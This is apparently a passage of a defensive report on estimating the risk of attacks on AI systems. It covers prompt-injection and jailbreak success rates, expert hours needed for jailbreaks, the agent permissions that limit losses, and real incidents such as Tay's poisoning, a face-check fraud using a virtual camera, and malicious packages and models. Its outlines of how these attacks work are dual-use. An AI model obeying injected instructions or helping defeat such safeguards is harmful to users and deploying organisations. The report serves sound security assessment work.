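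OpenAI also ran a test with GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks. It built GPT-Red because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Astra withstood 99.79 percent of the indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the test partly measures resistance to the kind of attacker Astra was trained against, and a different kind might succeed more often.

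One model's attack success rate doesn't apply to other models in its family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol. If the tests match, indirect attacks succeed against Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra. Newer models are also not always harder to attack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card of November 2026, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the models became less resistant during development to jailbreaks, attacks in which the user gets a model to give help that it should refuse. In response, the company adjusted what the models refuse.

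The tool an agent uses can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Adding Anthropic's safeguards, which are software around the model such as filters that screen what it reads, lowered that to 57.1 percent. VentureBeat reports a much larger reduction for Opus 4.8 in a browser, where safeguards cut adaptive attackers' success rate per attempt from 31.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

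The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try. The result is also specific to Anthropic's own software, so a company that connects the same model to its own browser tool may not get the same protection.

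The newest comparison comes from Gray Swan's tracker, which the company says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 2.3 percent within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models, including Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, came close behind. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3 percent. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it, and whoever deploys it has to supply the safeguards. Gray Swan has moved to a second version of its benchmark, so Argon's 2.3 percent can't be compared with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

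| Trial | Who ran it | Could the attacker adapt? | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent competition, 2025 | Gray Swan, with government institutes judging appeals | Yes, with immediate feedback | 12.7% of sessions; every model broken |
| Public contest, November 2026 | Gray Swan | Yes | 2.8% of messages; 0.3% to 11.4% by model |
| Opus 4.8 in a browser | Anthropic | Yes | 31.5% per attempt; 0.5% with safeguards |
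| Opus 5 on the joint benchmark | Anthropic | No, fixed list | 0.2% on one attempt; 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra on contest attacks | Gray Swan, for OpenAI | No, fixed list | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks | OpenAI | Automated attacker similar to the one used in training | 0.21% per query |
| Gemini 4 Argon in the tracker | Gray Swan | No, fixed list | 2.3% within 15 attacks |

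### Hours of expert work

UK AISI comes closer to measuring the effort an attack requires. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful requests, and records how long the search takes. The testers can adapt for as long as they like. Computer Weekly reports that they found weaknesses in every system they tested, but that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

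In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The most recent figure is from May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The models and requests differ, so the shorter time is not evidence that safeguards are weakening.

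Developers protect against some harms more than others, which the averages don't show. Davies reports that a jailbreak took five hours for requests about biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company can't assume that its customer records have the safeguards that took experts five hours to defeat. Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance, which agrees with the results of the 2025 competition. He attributes the gains in resistance to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

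Hours of work are easier to convert into money than success rates are. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200, which would deter someone who hopes to make $500. But that figure covers only the search for an attack. It excludes the years it took to become an expert, so it understates the cost to a novice. It also doesn't account for reuse, which costs almost nothing until the developer fixes the weakness.

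### From the trial to a deployment

These trials can't show how often real attackers will try. Participants in the 2025 competition made 1.8 million attempts because they could win prize money without risking prosecution. A clinic's booking agent might receive three hostile messages a year, and a large bank's thousands a day. Deployers have to estimate the chance of an attempt from other evidence, such as records of real prompt-injection incidents.

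The trials also can't show how a particular deployment will behave. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. An organisation adds its own instructions, tools and filters, and each can raise or lower the success rate. The feedback an attacker gets also varies by deployment. A stranger who hides instructions in an email may never learn whether the agent obeyed, much as an outsider can't see what an intrusion detector missed. But if the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

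Defences can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, a detection tool stopped slightly more attacks than the researchers' own defence. But it discarded every document it flagged, including information the agent needed, and under one attack the agent completed only 16.19 percent of its users' tasks. An assessor should therefore ask for both the task completion rate and the attack success rate.

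### Permissions and the worst loss

The developer mostly controls the success rate, but the organisation decides what its agent may do. An outsider can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent reads text the outsider can influence, has access to private data, and can send that data somewhere the outsider can collect it. If any of these conditions is missing, the theft fails even if the model obeys the attacker completely. Other harms don't require all three. An agent that can make payments can lose money without access to private data, and its worst loss depends on its spending limit.

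Suppose a clinic's agent reads incoming email, can open the records of all 100 patients and can send email to anyone. An attacker who writes to the clinic has a 2 percent chance of making the agent follow instructions, and each exposed record costs the clinic $500, so the worst loss from one successful attack is $50,000. If the clinic limits the agent to the record of the patient whose message it is handling, the worst loss falls to $500. The success rate stays at 2 percent because the model is no harder to fool.

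If every successful attack does as much damage as it can, the expected loss per attempt falls from $1,000 to $10. To get the same reduction by making the model more resistant, the clinic would have to cut the attack success rate from 2 percent to 0.02 percent. The attacker could still collect records one at a time, but each would require a separate successful attack, which would give the clinic more chances to notice. However, the agent can no longer do jobs that span several patients, such as finding everyone who is due for a check-up. The clinic could give those jobs to a second agent that reads no outside email.

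Software has to enforce the limit on which records a model can reach. The medical clerk in the 2025 competition was instructed to look up only the current patient, but its lookup tool accepted any patient's number. Anyone who got the model to ignore its instructions could therefore reach the other 99 records. If the tool had refused every number but the current patient's, the same attack would have exposed none of them.

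OpenAI tested the effect of instructions alone, using a confirmation policy that tells an agent when to ask the user for approval. The tests gave agents ambiguous tasks in realistic office software, so they measure the agents' own mistakes more than an attacker's success. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent of cases, and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve, at 4.5 percent with the policy and 4.3 percent without it.

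Some developers now build limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system based on information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and blocks actions that its rules forbid for data from that source. Microsoft aims to rule out indirect prompt injection with certainty instead of making it less likely. Such a guarantee covers only the actions that the rules forbid, so somebody still has to decide which of the agent's permissions are worth the possible loss.

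## Records of real attacks

Trials measure how well an attack works when somebody tries it. To estimate how often people try, and how much damage they do when they succeed, an assessor can look at records of past incidents. Only incidents in which a machine-learning system was the target count. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam emails, for example, hasn't attacked the chatbot. The records also mix attacks by criminals with demonstrations by researchers, and an assessor has to separate the two before counting.

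### What the databases contain

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, with case studies. ATLAS had 42 case studies in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. EC-Council, a security training company, puts the number at 57 on an undated page.

This growth doesn't mean that attacks are becoming more common, because more contributors would lengthen the list even if the number of attacks stayed the same. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which 16 companies helped MITRE add more than 20 case studies and make it easier for outsiders to submit new ones.

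Many of the case studies aren't malicious attacks. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early version of the list, presents eleven cases as evidence that attacks happen outside the laboratory. In at least five of them, researchers were testing a system or had found a flaw and reported it. MITRE's own red team carried out one of the five, against a commercial face-identification service.

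MITRE now labels its cases to make the difference clear. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, an unofficial copy of MITRE's record, lists the red team's case as an "exercise". PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware* lists a tax fraud in China as an "incident". That page describes a technique, buying ordinary hardware for use in an attack, which MITRE grades as "realized", meaning that real attackers have used it. One case is enough for this grade, so the grade does not show how often attackers use a technique.

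Demonstrations are still being added to the list. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports on a case study that MITRE published in December 2025. The red team of iProov, a biometrics company, used face-swapping software to pass a remote identity check in a test environment. The case is evidence that such checks can be easy to fool, but it involved no criminal or victim.

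The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, covers harm from AI systems more broadly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) point out that the database relies on public reports and mostly covers failures and misuse, with little on deliberate manipulation. Their report summarises a workshop that CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022 for security staff, researchers, lawyers and officials.

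The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives a unique number to each publicly disclosed flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has ever exploited it. The workshop's participants thought that CVE could cover many flaws in AI systems, but Musser and colleagues describe several problems with using it this way. It is often unclear what counts as a flaw, since someone can defeat face recognition just by putting on sunglasses. A flaw may disappear when the developer next retrains the model, or exist only in one customer's version of it. The number of CVE entries for AI products is therefore a poor guide even to how many flaws there are.

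### How phishers get past a detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used adversarial examples and found no evidence of any (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023). The title refers to the kind of calculation that RAND's simulated attackers used to decide how to alter each pixel.

They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a detector it uses to find phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords or money. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain how one such detector works in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*. It compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands' websites. It treats the page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's site but doesn't belong to the brand, and as harmless if the resemblance is weak. Security staff check the pages in between by hand.

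In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. Neither the unfamiliar pages nor these tricks required knowledge of the model.

Draganovic and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, refer to more than 9,000 "evasions" in a month. The word overstates what happened, because the detector had marked the pages as uncertain and staff reviewed them. Calculating a success rate would also require the total number of phishing pages that the detector handled that month. The figure does show that attempts to evade this kind of system are routine, which an assessor can't say of most other kinds.

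A phishing page that gets past a detector doesn't harm anyone until a person believes it. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past a working detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily spotted others. The researchers deliberately chose both good and bad imitations, so the results don't show what share of all such pages would fool people. But they describe most of the pages they received as poorly made, so counting the pages the detector missed would greatly overstate the number of victims.

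Apruzzese and colleagues' other two case studies suggest why attackers rarely use gradients. One describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning, the kind of model that researchers most often attack, is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. An attacker who fooled only that layer's model would still have to get past the other layers. The result is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which action gave them away.

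The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing inside it, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to finish. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal whose time costs money but whose queries are free might prefer the third-place team's approach, although most researchers would rate the winning team's attack as stronger. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three of them gave an attack's cost in money.

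Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He thinks the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many attacks with nothing obvious in common, not calculating an adversarial example. If he is right, free software for making adversarial examples does little to lower a criminal's costs.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that attackers never use gradients. A page designed with gradients can look the same as one adjusted by hand. The researchers published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if those pages were a random sample, and an expert could recognise every page that involved gradients and found none, gradients could still have been used in about 3 percent of the pages the sample represents. As recently as May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the finding that there is no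 concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past an intrusion detector.

### Eight well-known cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked whether the best-known "real-world" attacks should be called that. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added several prominent examples from research. They left out cases that had no detailed account elsewhere or in which people had fooled the system without using software to find the weakness. For each of the remaining eight, they considered whether a real attacker would have had a motive, whether an easier method existed, and whether ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack.

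| Case | What happened | Raff and colleagues' objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers made malware look safe by adding text associated with trusted programs | Researchers reported it; no confirmed malicious use |
| Online translation | Researchers copied a model for one pair of languages | Academic test; little reason for a real thief to do it |
| Clearview AI | A face-recognition company left its training data and code exposed | An outsider reported it; no confirmed malicious use |
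| Patterned hat | Researchers used a printed patch to defeat face recognition | Academic test; the patch attracts attention |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied the model and used the copy to evade it | Researchers reported it; other parts of the filter still worked |
| Chinese tax fraud | Criminals fooled a face check and collected $77 million | Ordinary security measures would have largely prevented it |
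| Bing and Google | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | None |
| Voice check | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Academic test; needs a known room; other checks would stop it |

Of the eight cases, only the tax fraud was clearly a crime with a financial loss. The search case met Raff and colleagues' standard for realism, but it was a dispute between two companies, and Microsoft denied the accusation as Google described it. Neither the alleged copying nor its detection required machine learning. The eight cases can't be used to estimate an attack rate, because Raff and colleagues chose them for their prominence.

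Some of the objections are stronger than others. Raff and colleagues argue that a thief might as well build their own translation service, because copying a whole one would mean repeating the attack for more than 5,000 pairs of languages. But a thief who only wanted to translate between English and Chinese could stop after one. The researchers' objection to the tax fraud concerns how to prevent such attacks, not whether they happen. The tax office hadn't taken the measures in question, and the criminals got the money.

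Leaving out attacks that people carry out by hand also makes the record look smaller. Raff and colleagues left them out, which excluded the attack on Tay, one of the most famous on a machine-learning system. That choice makes sense for their cost model, which they built to work out whether companies should pay for models hardened against adversarial examples. But an assessor who wants to know how often people attack a system should count simple tricks that work.

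### Attacks with known consequences

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users deliberately fed it material that led it to post racist messages. This was a poisoning attack by people who knew nothing about the model. They only needed to be able to talk to it, because Microsoft let it learn from live messages without anyone approving the changes. Raff and colleagues, citing an account Ernest Davis published that year, describe the loss as damage to public relations and don't estimate its size. They argue that having people review the incoming data and each new version would have cost little by comparison.

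The Chinese tax fraud required more preparation. The criminals obtained photographs of other people and turned them into videos of moving faces that seemed to respond to the system's instructions. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how they fed the video to the face-recognition service through a virtual camera, a program that presents a recording to other software as if it came from a real camera. The service accepted them as the people in the photographs. They needed the photographs, some equipment and user access to the service, but no access to the model itself. Like an attacker who uploads files to a content filter, they bypassed the physical camera and so avoided the obstacles that defeated RAND's printed patches.

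The accounts differ on who paid. Raff and colleagues, citing a 2021 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, write that the criminals invoiced the government. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, two people used a shell company to send invoices through the tax system to supposed clients, starting in 2018. If the clients paid, most of the loss fell on people outside the office that ran the face check, and an assessment limited to the office's own losses would have left it out. The $77 million is the total for the whole scheme, so an assessor would need to know how many times the criminals fooled the system to calculate the loss per successful attack.

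AVID credits the case to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and took its entry from ATLAS. The two records therefore do not independently confirm each other, and anyone who adds up cases across databases may count the same fraud several times.

Supply-chain attacks target the software and models that developers download to build their own systems. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes one from late 2022. An attacker published a malicious package called torchtriton in the main public collection of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, so some developers who wanted the real component installed the fake. The package sent the attacker usernames, network addresses, system settings and files from the developer's home directory.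 The attacker needed only permission to publish in the collection, which is open to the public. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, cite a 2023 report for this account and do not give the number of victims or any financial loss.

Researchers have reported a similar problem with complete models. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for anyone to download. The models came in a common file format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file. Users or security researchers were still finding such models there in early 2025, long after the danger was known. These findings are better evidence of attempted attacks than of damage, because a count of malicious files doesn't show how many people opened one or what harm it did.

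In both supply-chain attacks, the attackers used AI tools as bait to run code on developers' computers and steal data. Neither attack changed what a working model predicted or wrote, so a narrow definition of an attack on machine learning would exclude them. An organisation that plans to download a public model should still include them, because it would face the same risk.

### Flaws with no known victim

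Smith and Ingram also list weaknesses in AI products that they don't connect to any malicious attack. An attacker could have extracted data from Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant through the documents it consults to answer questions. LangChain, a toolkit that connects language models to other software, had a flaw in its mathematics component, with a CVE number from 2023, that let an attacker run code of their choice. Errors in how developers built and released TensorFlow, a toolkit for making models, could have let an attacker publish a malicious version.

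These flaws belong in an assessment of ease of attack. A buyer of an assistant like Copilot has good reason to ask whether an outsider's document could make it leak data. But counting the flaws as incidents would inflate the estimated chance of an attempt. It would also penalise companies that look for weaknesses and publish them, since they would appear to suffer more attacks than competitors that don't.

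### From a count to a rate

Suppose that the databases contain n attacks on a certain kind of system, that N such systems are in use, and that a share d of attacks comes to light and reaches a database. Then

attacks per system = n ÷ (N × d).

In an invented example with 10 recorded attacks and 100,000 systems, there has been one attack for every 10,000 systems if every attack is on record, but one for every 10 systems if only one attack in 1,000 is on record. The real values of N and d are both unknown. For N, Musser and colleagues note that nobody keeps a standard record of AI models and datasets and their weaknesses, so it is hard to say how many vulnerable systems are in use.

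The value of d is probably small. Musser and colleagues point out that many security teams lack the machine-learning expertise needed to recognise some attacks. An organisation that does recognise one has little incentive to publicise it, and at the time of the workshop there was no trusted place to report it in confidence. Several participants from industry and government said that they would benefit from sharing information regularly but that no network for this existed. ATLAS has since made it easier to submit cases, but a company still has to notice an attack and be willing to describe it.

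Publicity also affects which attacks reach the databases. Tay's messages were public as soon as it posted them. A competitor can copy a company's model through thousands of paid queries without any public sign of the theft, and the company may mistake the competitor for a good customer. Security companies have a commercial reason to publish demonstrations against the kind of product they protect. As a result, the databases contain many striking failures and clever demonstrations, but probably underrepresent thefts that attract no attention.

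### Rare or unseen?

One explanation for why so few attacks are on record is that attackers have easier options. Raff and colleagues give the example of a criminal who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, which would take far less effort by altering the patient's record than by altering a medical scan so that a model misreads it. Malware authors can likewise use standard tools to hide their programs from antivirus software, without studying the detection model. If so, better reporting would reveal few additional attacks of the kind that researchers study, although Raff and colleagues expect those attacks to become more attractive as organisations block the easier ones.

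The other explanation is that most attacks go unseen. The workshop's participants expected attacks to stay mostly unnoticed until long after they had succeeded. A poisoned model can behave normally in every routine test, as Hu and colleagues' agents did. An input that gets past a filter looks to the filter's owner like any harmless input.

The better explanation depends on the attack. Phishing pages, spam and malware leave copies that defenders can keep and study. Researchers who examined such copies found many attempts but no sign that attackers had used gradients, so it is reasonable to expect frequent, simple attacks on these systems. Extraction and poisoning leave much less to study, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

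The evidence that attacks are rare is also older than many of the systems people now want to deploy. Apruzzese and colleagues used phishing data from 2022, the workshop took place the same year, and Raff and colleagues published in 2023. None of this evidence could include attacks on the agents that companies now connect to email and customer records. Raff and colleagues also put the chance of a poisoning attack close to zero, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to try something else. Souly and colleagues have since planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Their result weakens the argument that poisoning takes too much effort, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to do it.

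An organisation whose system is already in use can collect better evidence itself. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand. If a careful check of 1,000 decisions finds no attack, attacks probably make up less than 0.3 percent of the total. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still face almost 3,000 attacks a day, so it needs a much larger sample.

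Such a check works for evasion, because a person can see that a phishing page has passed as harmless, but not for extraction, where each query may look innocent. To detect extraction, Raff and colleagues suggest looking at how each customer uses the service. A customer who appears to live in France but uses a translation service for many pairs of languages, none including French, may be copying the model. The customer might instead be a linguist, so the company would have to ask before counting it as an attack.

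## Surveys of organisations that use machine learning

An anonymous survey can reach organisations that don't disclose attacks and so don't appear in incident databases. It can also ask whether organisations assess a system before deploying it, which incident records rarely show.

### Interviews at 28 organisations

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 28 organisations, ranging from small businesses to government bodies and some of the largest US companies. The interviewers all worked for Microsoft, which sells machine-learning services. At each organisation they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security.

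All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their systems. The introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, but both are large majorities. Some security staff assumed that the makers of popular toolkits had already dealt with such attacks.

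The interviewers also asked which attack would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, and copying a model came second with six. Evasion got two, and nobody chose evasion with physical objects, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The votes add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each could choose only one attack. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered the attack on Tay. The question was only about damage, so an organisation could choose poisoning even if it thought the attack unlikely.

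Kumar and colleagues propose that developers address the impact of an attack through threat modelling, while an independent red team addresses its likelihood by trying to break the system. Comiter proposes red-teaming as a way to understand damage. The two proposals partly agree, because Comiter's "damage" includes likelihood, and a red team that attacks the whole system can also reveal consequences. A red team can't measure how often anyone will try to attack, so the threat model still has to cover that.

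These interviews predate AI agents and are now mainly of historical interest. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. If those organisations were so poorly prepared, others were probably no better prepared.

### How many had met an attack

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, in at least 26 countries. The survey was anonymous and unpaid. When asked whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, 24 participants (17.3 percent) said yes, and they then described the most severe case.

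| What they described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attacks not aimed at machine learning, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. That leaves three probable attacks, reported by about 2 percent of the sample. In one, people used spam to improve their results in a job search. In another, a partner company's staff stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. The third participant wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs.

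The survey may also have missed some attacks. One participant described users who tested which comments would trigger spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned. The participant mentioned this only when answering a later question about a different kind of attack.

Near the end of their paper, Grosse and colleagues refer to "our 16% exposure". They don't say how they calculated it, but it presumably comes from the same answers as the 17.3 percent. They warn that it doesn't account for systems that are virtually impossible to attack because of how the organisation deploys them. If a quarter of the systems could not be attacked, an overall exposure of 16 percent would mean an exposure of about 21 percent among the rest.

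The 16 percent figure has other limitations that matter more to an assessor, and because of them it does not estimate the chance of an attempted attack. The question set no time limit, so the answers don't give a yearly rate. The survey counted people rather than systems, and some participants work on several systems while others work on none in use. About a quarter of the participants were academics without industry experience. The figure also includes data breaches and theft of computing power.

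Another question came closer to that. Participants rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months, and 17.2 percent chose high or very high, while about half chose low or very low. But "high" might mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another.

### Why practitioners think an attack matters

Grosse and colleagues then described several attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked participants whether each was relevant to their work and why. Poisoning got the highest average rating, but it was also listed first, and the researchers think participants may have tired as they went on. The researchers also included one invented attack, in which training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it far below the real ones, but some still called it highly relevant.

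The researchers grouped the reasons. The "relevance" group includes how easy the attack is, whether the attacker is credible and whether the attack fits the application. The "impact" group covers consequences such as financial loss, leaked business information, wrong decisions and harm to people. The table lists common reasons and how many times each occurred.

| Attack | Why it is relevant | Why it is not |
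|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Fits the application (10); harms the model's performance (9) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14); doesn't fit the use (9); no credible attacker (8) |
| Evasion | Harms performance (11); easy to do (4); leads to wrong decisions (4) | Attacker can't reach the inputs (11); doesn't fit the use (10); no credible attacker (7) |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Data breach (21) | Doesn't fit the use (10); data not sensitive (9) |
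| Copying the model | Loss of intellectual property (8); general harm to the business (5); profit for a competitor (5) | Doesn't fit the use (13); outsiders can't query the model (7) |

Participants who thought an attack relevant wrote mostly about damage, while those who thought it irrelevant wrote mostly about access, motive and use. Both kinds of reason may be sound, but each usually answers only one of the two questions. A bank might worry about the theft of a model that nobody outside can query, or ignore an unlikely attack that could ruin it. An assessor who interviews staff should ask about both ease and damage for every attack. Grosse and colleagues suggest using their two groups of reasons as a guide.

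Some respondents dismissed attacks for wrong or incomplete reasons. Five people who dismissed evasion wrote about training data, which evasion doesn't alter. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the data, but the saboteurs in the clearest poisoning case handled the data as part of their job.

Concern also depended on training. Participants who had studied attacks on machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant, but having experienced a circumvention made no detectable difference. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) also found more concern among people with a security background in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, but they surveyed only 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 security conference and a university's alumni network. If concern follows training, the average level of concern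 in a survey depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit.

### What outsiders can reach

Practitioners' knowledge of their own systems is more useful than their level of concern. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what third parties could access.

| Part of the system | Not accessible | Open to third parties |
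|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting inputs | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

A third of participants reported that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but nothing more, which was the most common arrangement. A quarter gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1 percent of the systems met the conditions for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6 percent for black-box evasion. Few of these organisations therefore face the situation that white-box laboratory tests describe, unless someone steals the model or builds a good copy to practise on.

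Attackers can sometimes reach training data even when an organisation keeps it private. Among participants whose data was inaccessible, at least four in ten had taken some of it from public sources, and one in ten had taken more than three quarters of it from them. An attacker could alter such data before the organisation collects it, as Carlini and colleagues showed with lapsed web addresses. Almost half of all participants also adapted models from others, who might have poisoned them.

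Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in published research. In a set of 16 poisoning papers, every attacker altered at least 10 percent of the training data. About half of the participants took less than 10 percent of their data from public sources, so those attacks couldn't work against them through public data alone. The mismatch is probably larger, because no attacker controls all the public data an organisation collects. However, poisoning may still be feasible, since some attacks, such as Souly and colleagues' backdoor, need far less data.

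The researchers made a similar comparison for the number of queries.

| Queries an outsider can make | Participants | Papers on copying models that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Of the 40 attacks, 35 needed at least 100 queries, and only about 29 percent of participants allowed that many. Organisations tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because an organisation can easily change them.

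People who knew more about AI security did not report giving outsiders less access to their systems. Grosse and colleagues used a strict statistical test, so they may have missed a weak correlation. But if organisations with such expertise routinely asked how easy their systems were to attack, they would probably restrict access more. The researchers suggest that access may depend instead on business models or the type of application.

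The results provide little evidence about prompt injection because the researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. This excluded many organisations that deploy a language model they bought. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6 percent, which assumes a random sample. But they recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the true error could be much larger.

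### Assessment before deployment in 2025 and 2026

For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked organisations whether they have a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, which is almost exactly what Comiter would want to know. The share that said yes rose from 37 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in 2026. In 2026, 40 percent reviewed their tools periodically, 24 percent assessed them once, and about a third had no such process.

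The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services and so benefits when companies worry about AI security. The 804 respondents, in 92 countries, were senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, so they are not a cross-section of ordinary businesses.

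In late 2025, the research firm Ipsos surveyed random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) reports that 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24 percent of that group had practices to manage the security risks of AI. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

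The two surveys are consistent with each other. More than half of the businesses in the British survey were micro businesses, which rarely have security staff. Its 24 percent was calculated from a group that also included businesses only considering AI, which had less reason to act. An earlier UK government document, *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, counted only organisations already using AI and found that 47 percent had no specific security practices for it.

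An organisation that answered yes in either survey may not have asked how easy an attack would be or what harm it would do. A company that checks only whether its supplier encrypts customer data could truthfully say that it assesses its AI tools. Researchers would learn more by asking to see the latest assessment and checking whether it names an attacker and estimates a loss.

### Why surveys can't give an attack rate

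The meaning of "attack" varies widely between surveys. In the British survey, 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or cyber attack of any kind in the past year, and 38 percent reported phishing. The 43 percent figure therefore mostly reflects phishing and is not an estimate of the chance of an attack on a model.

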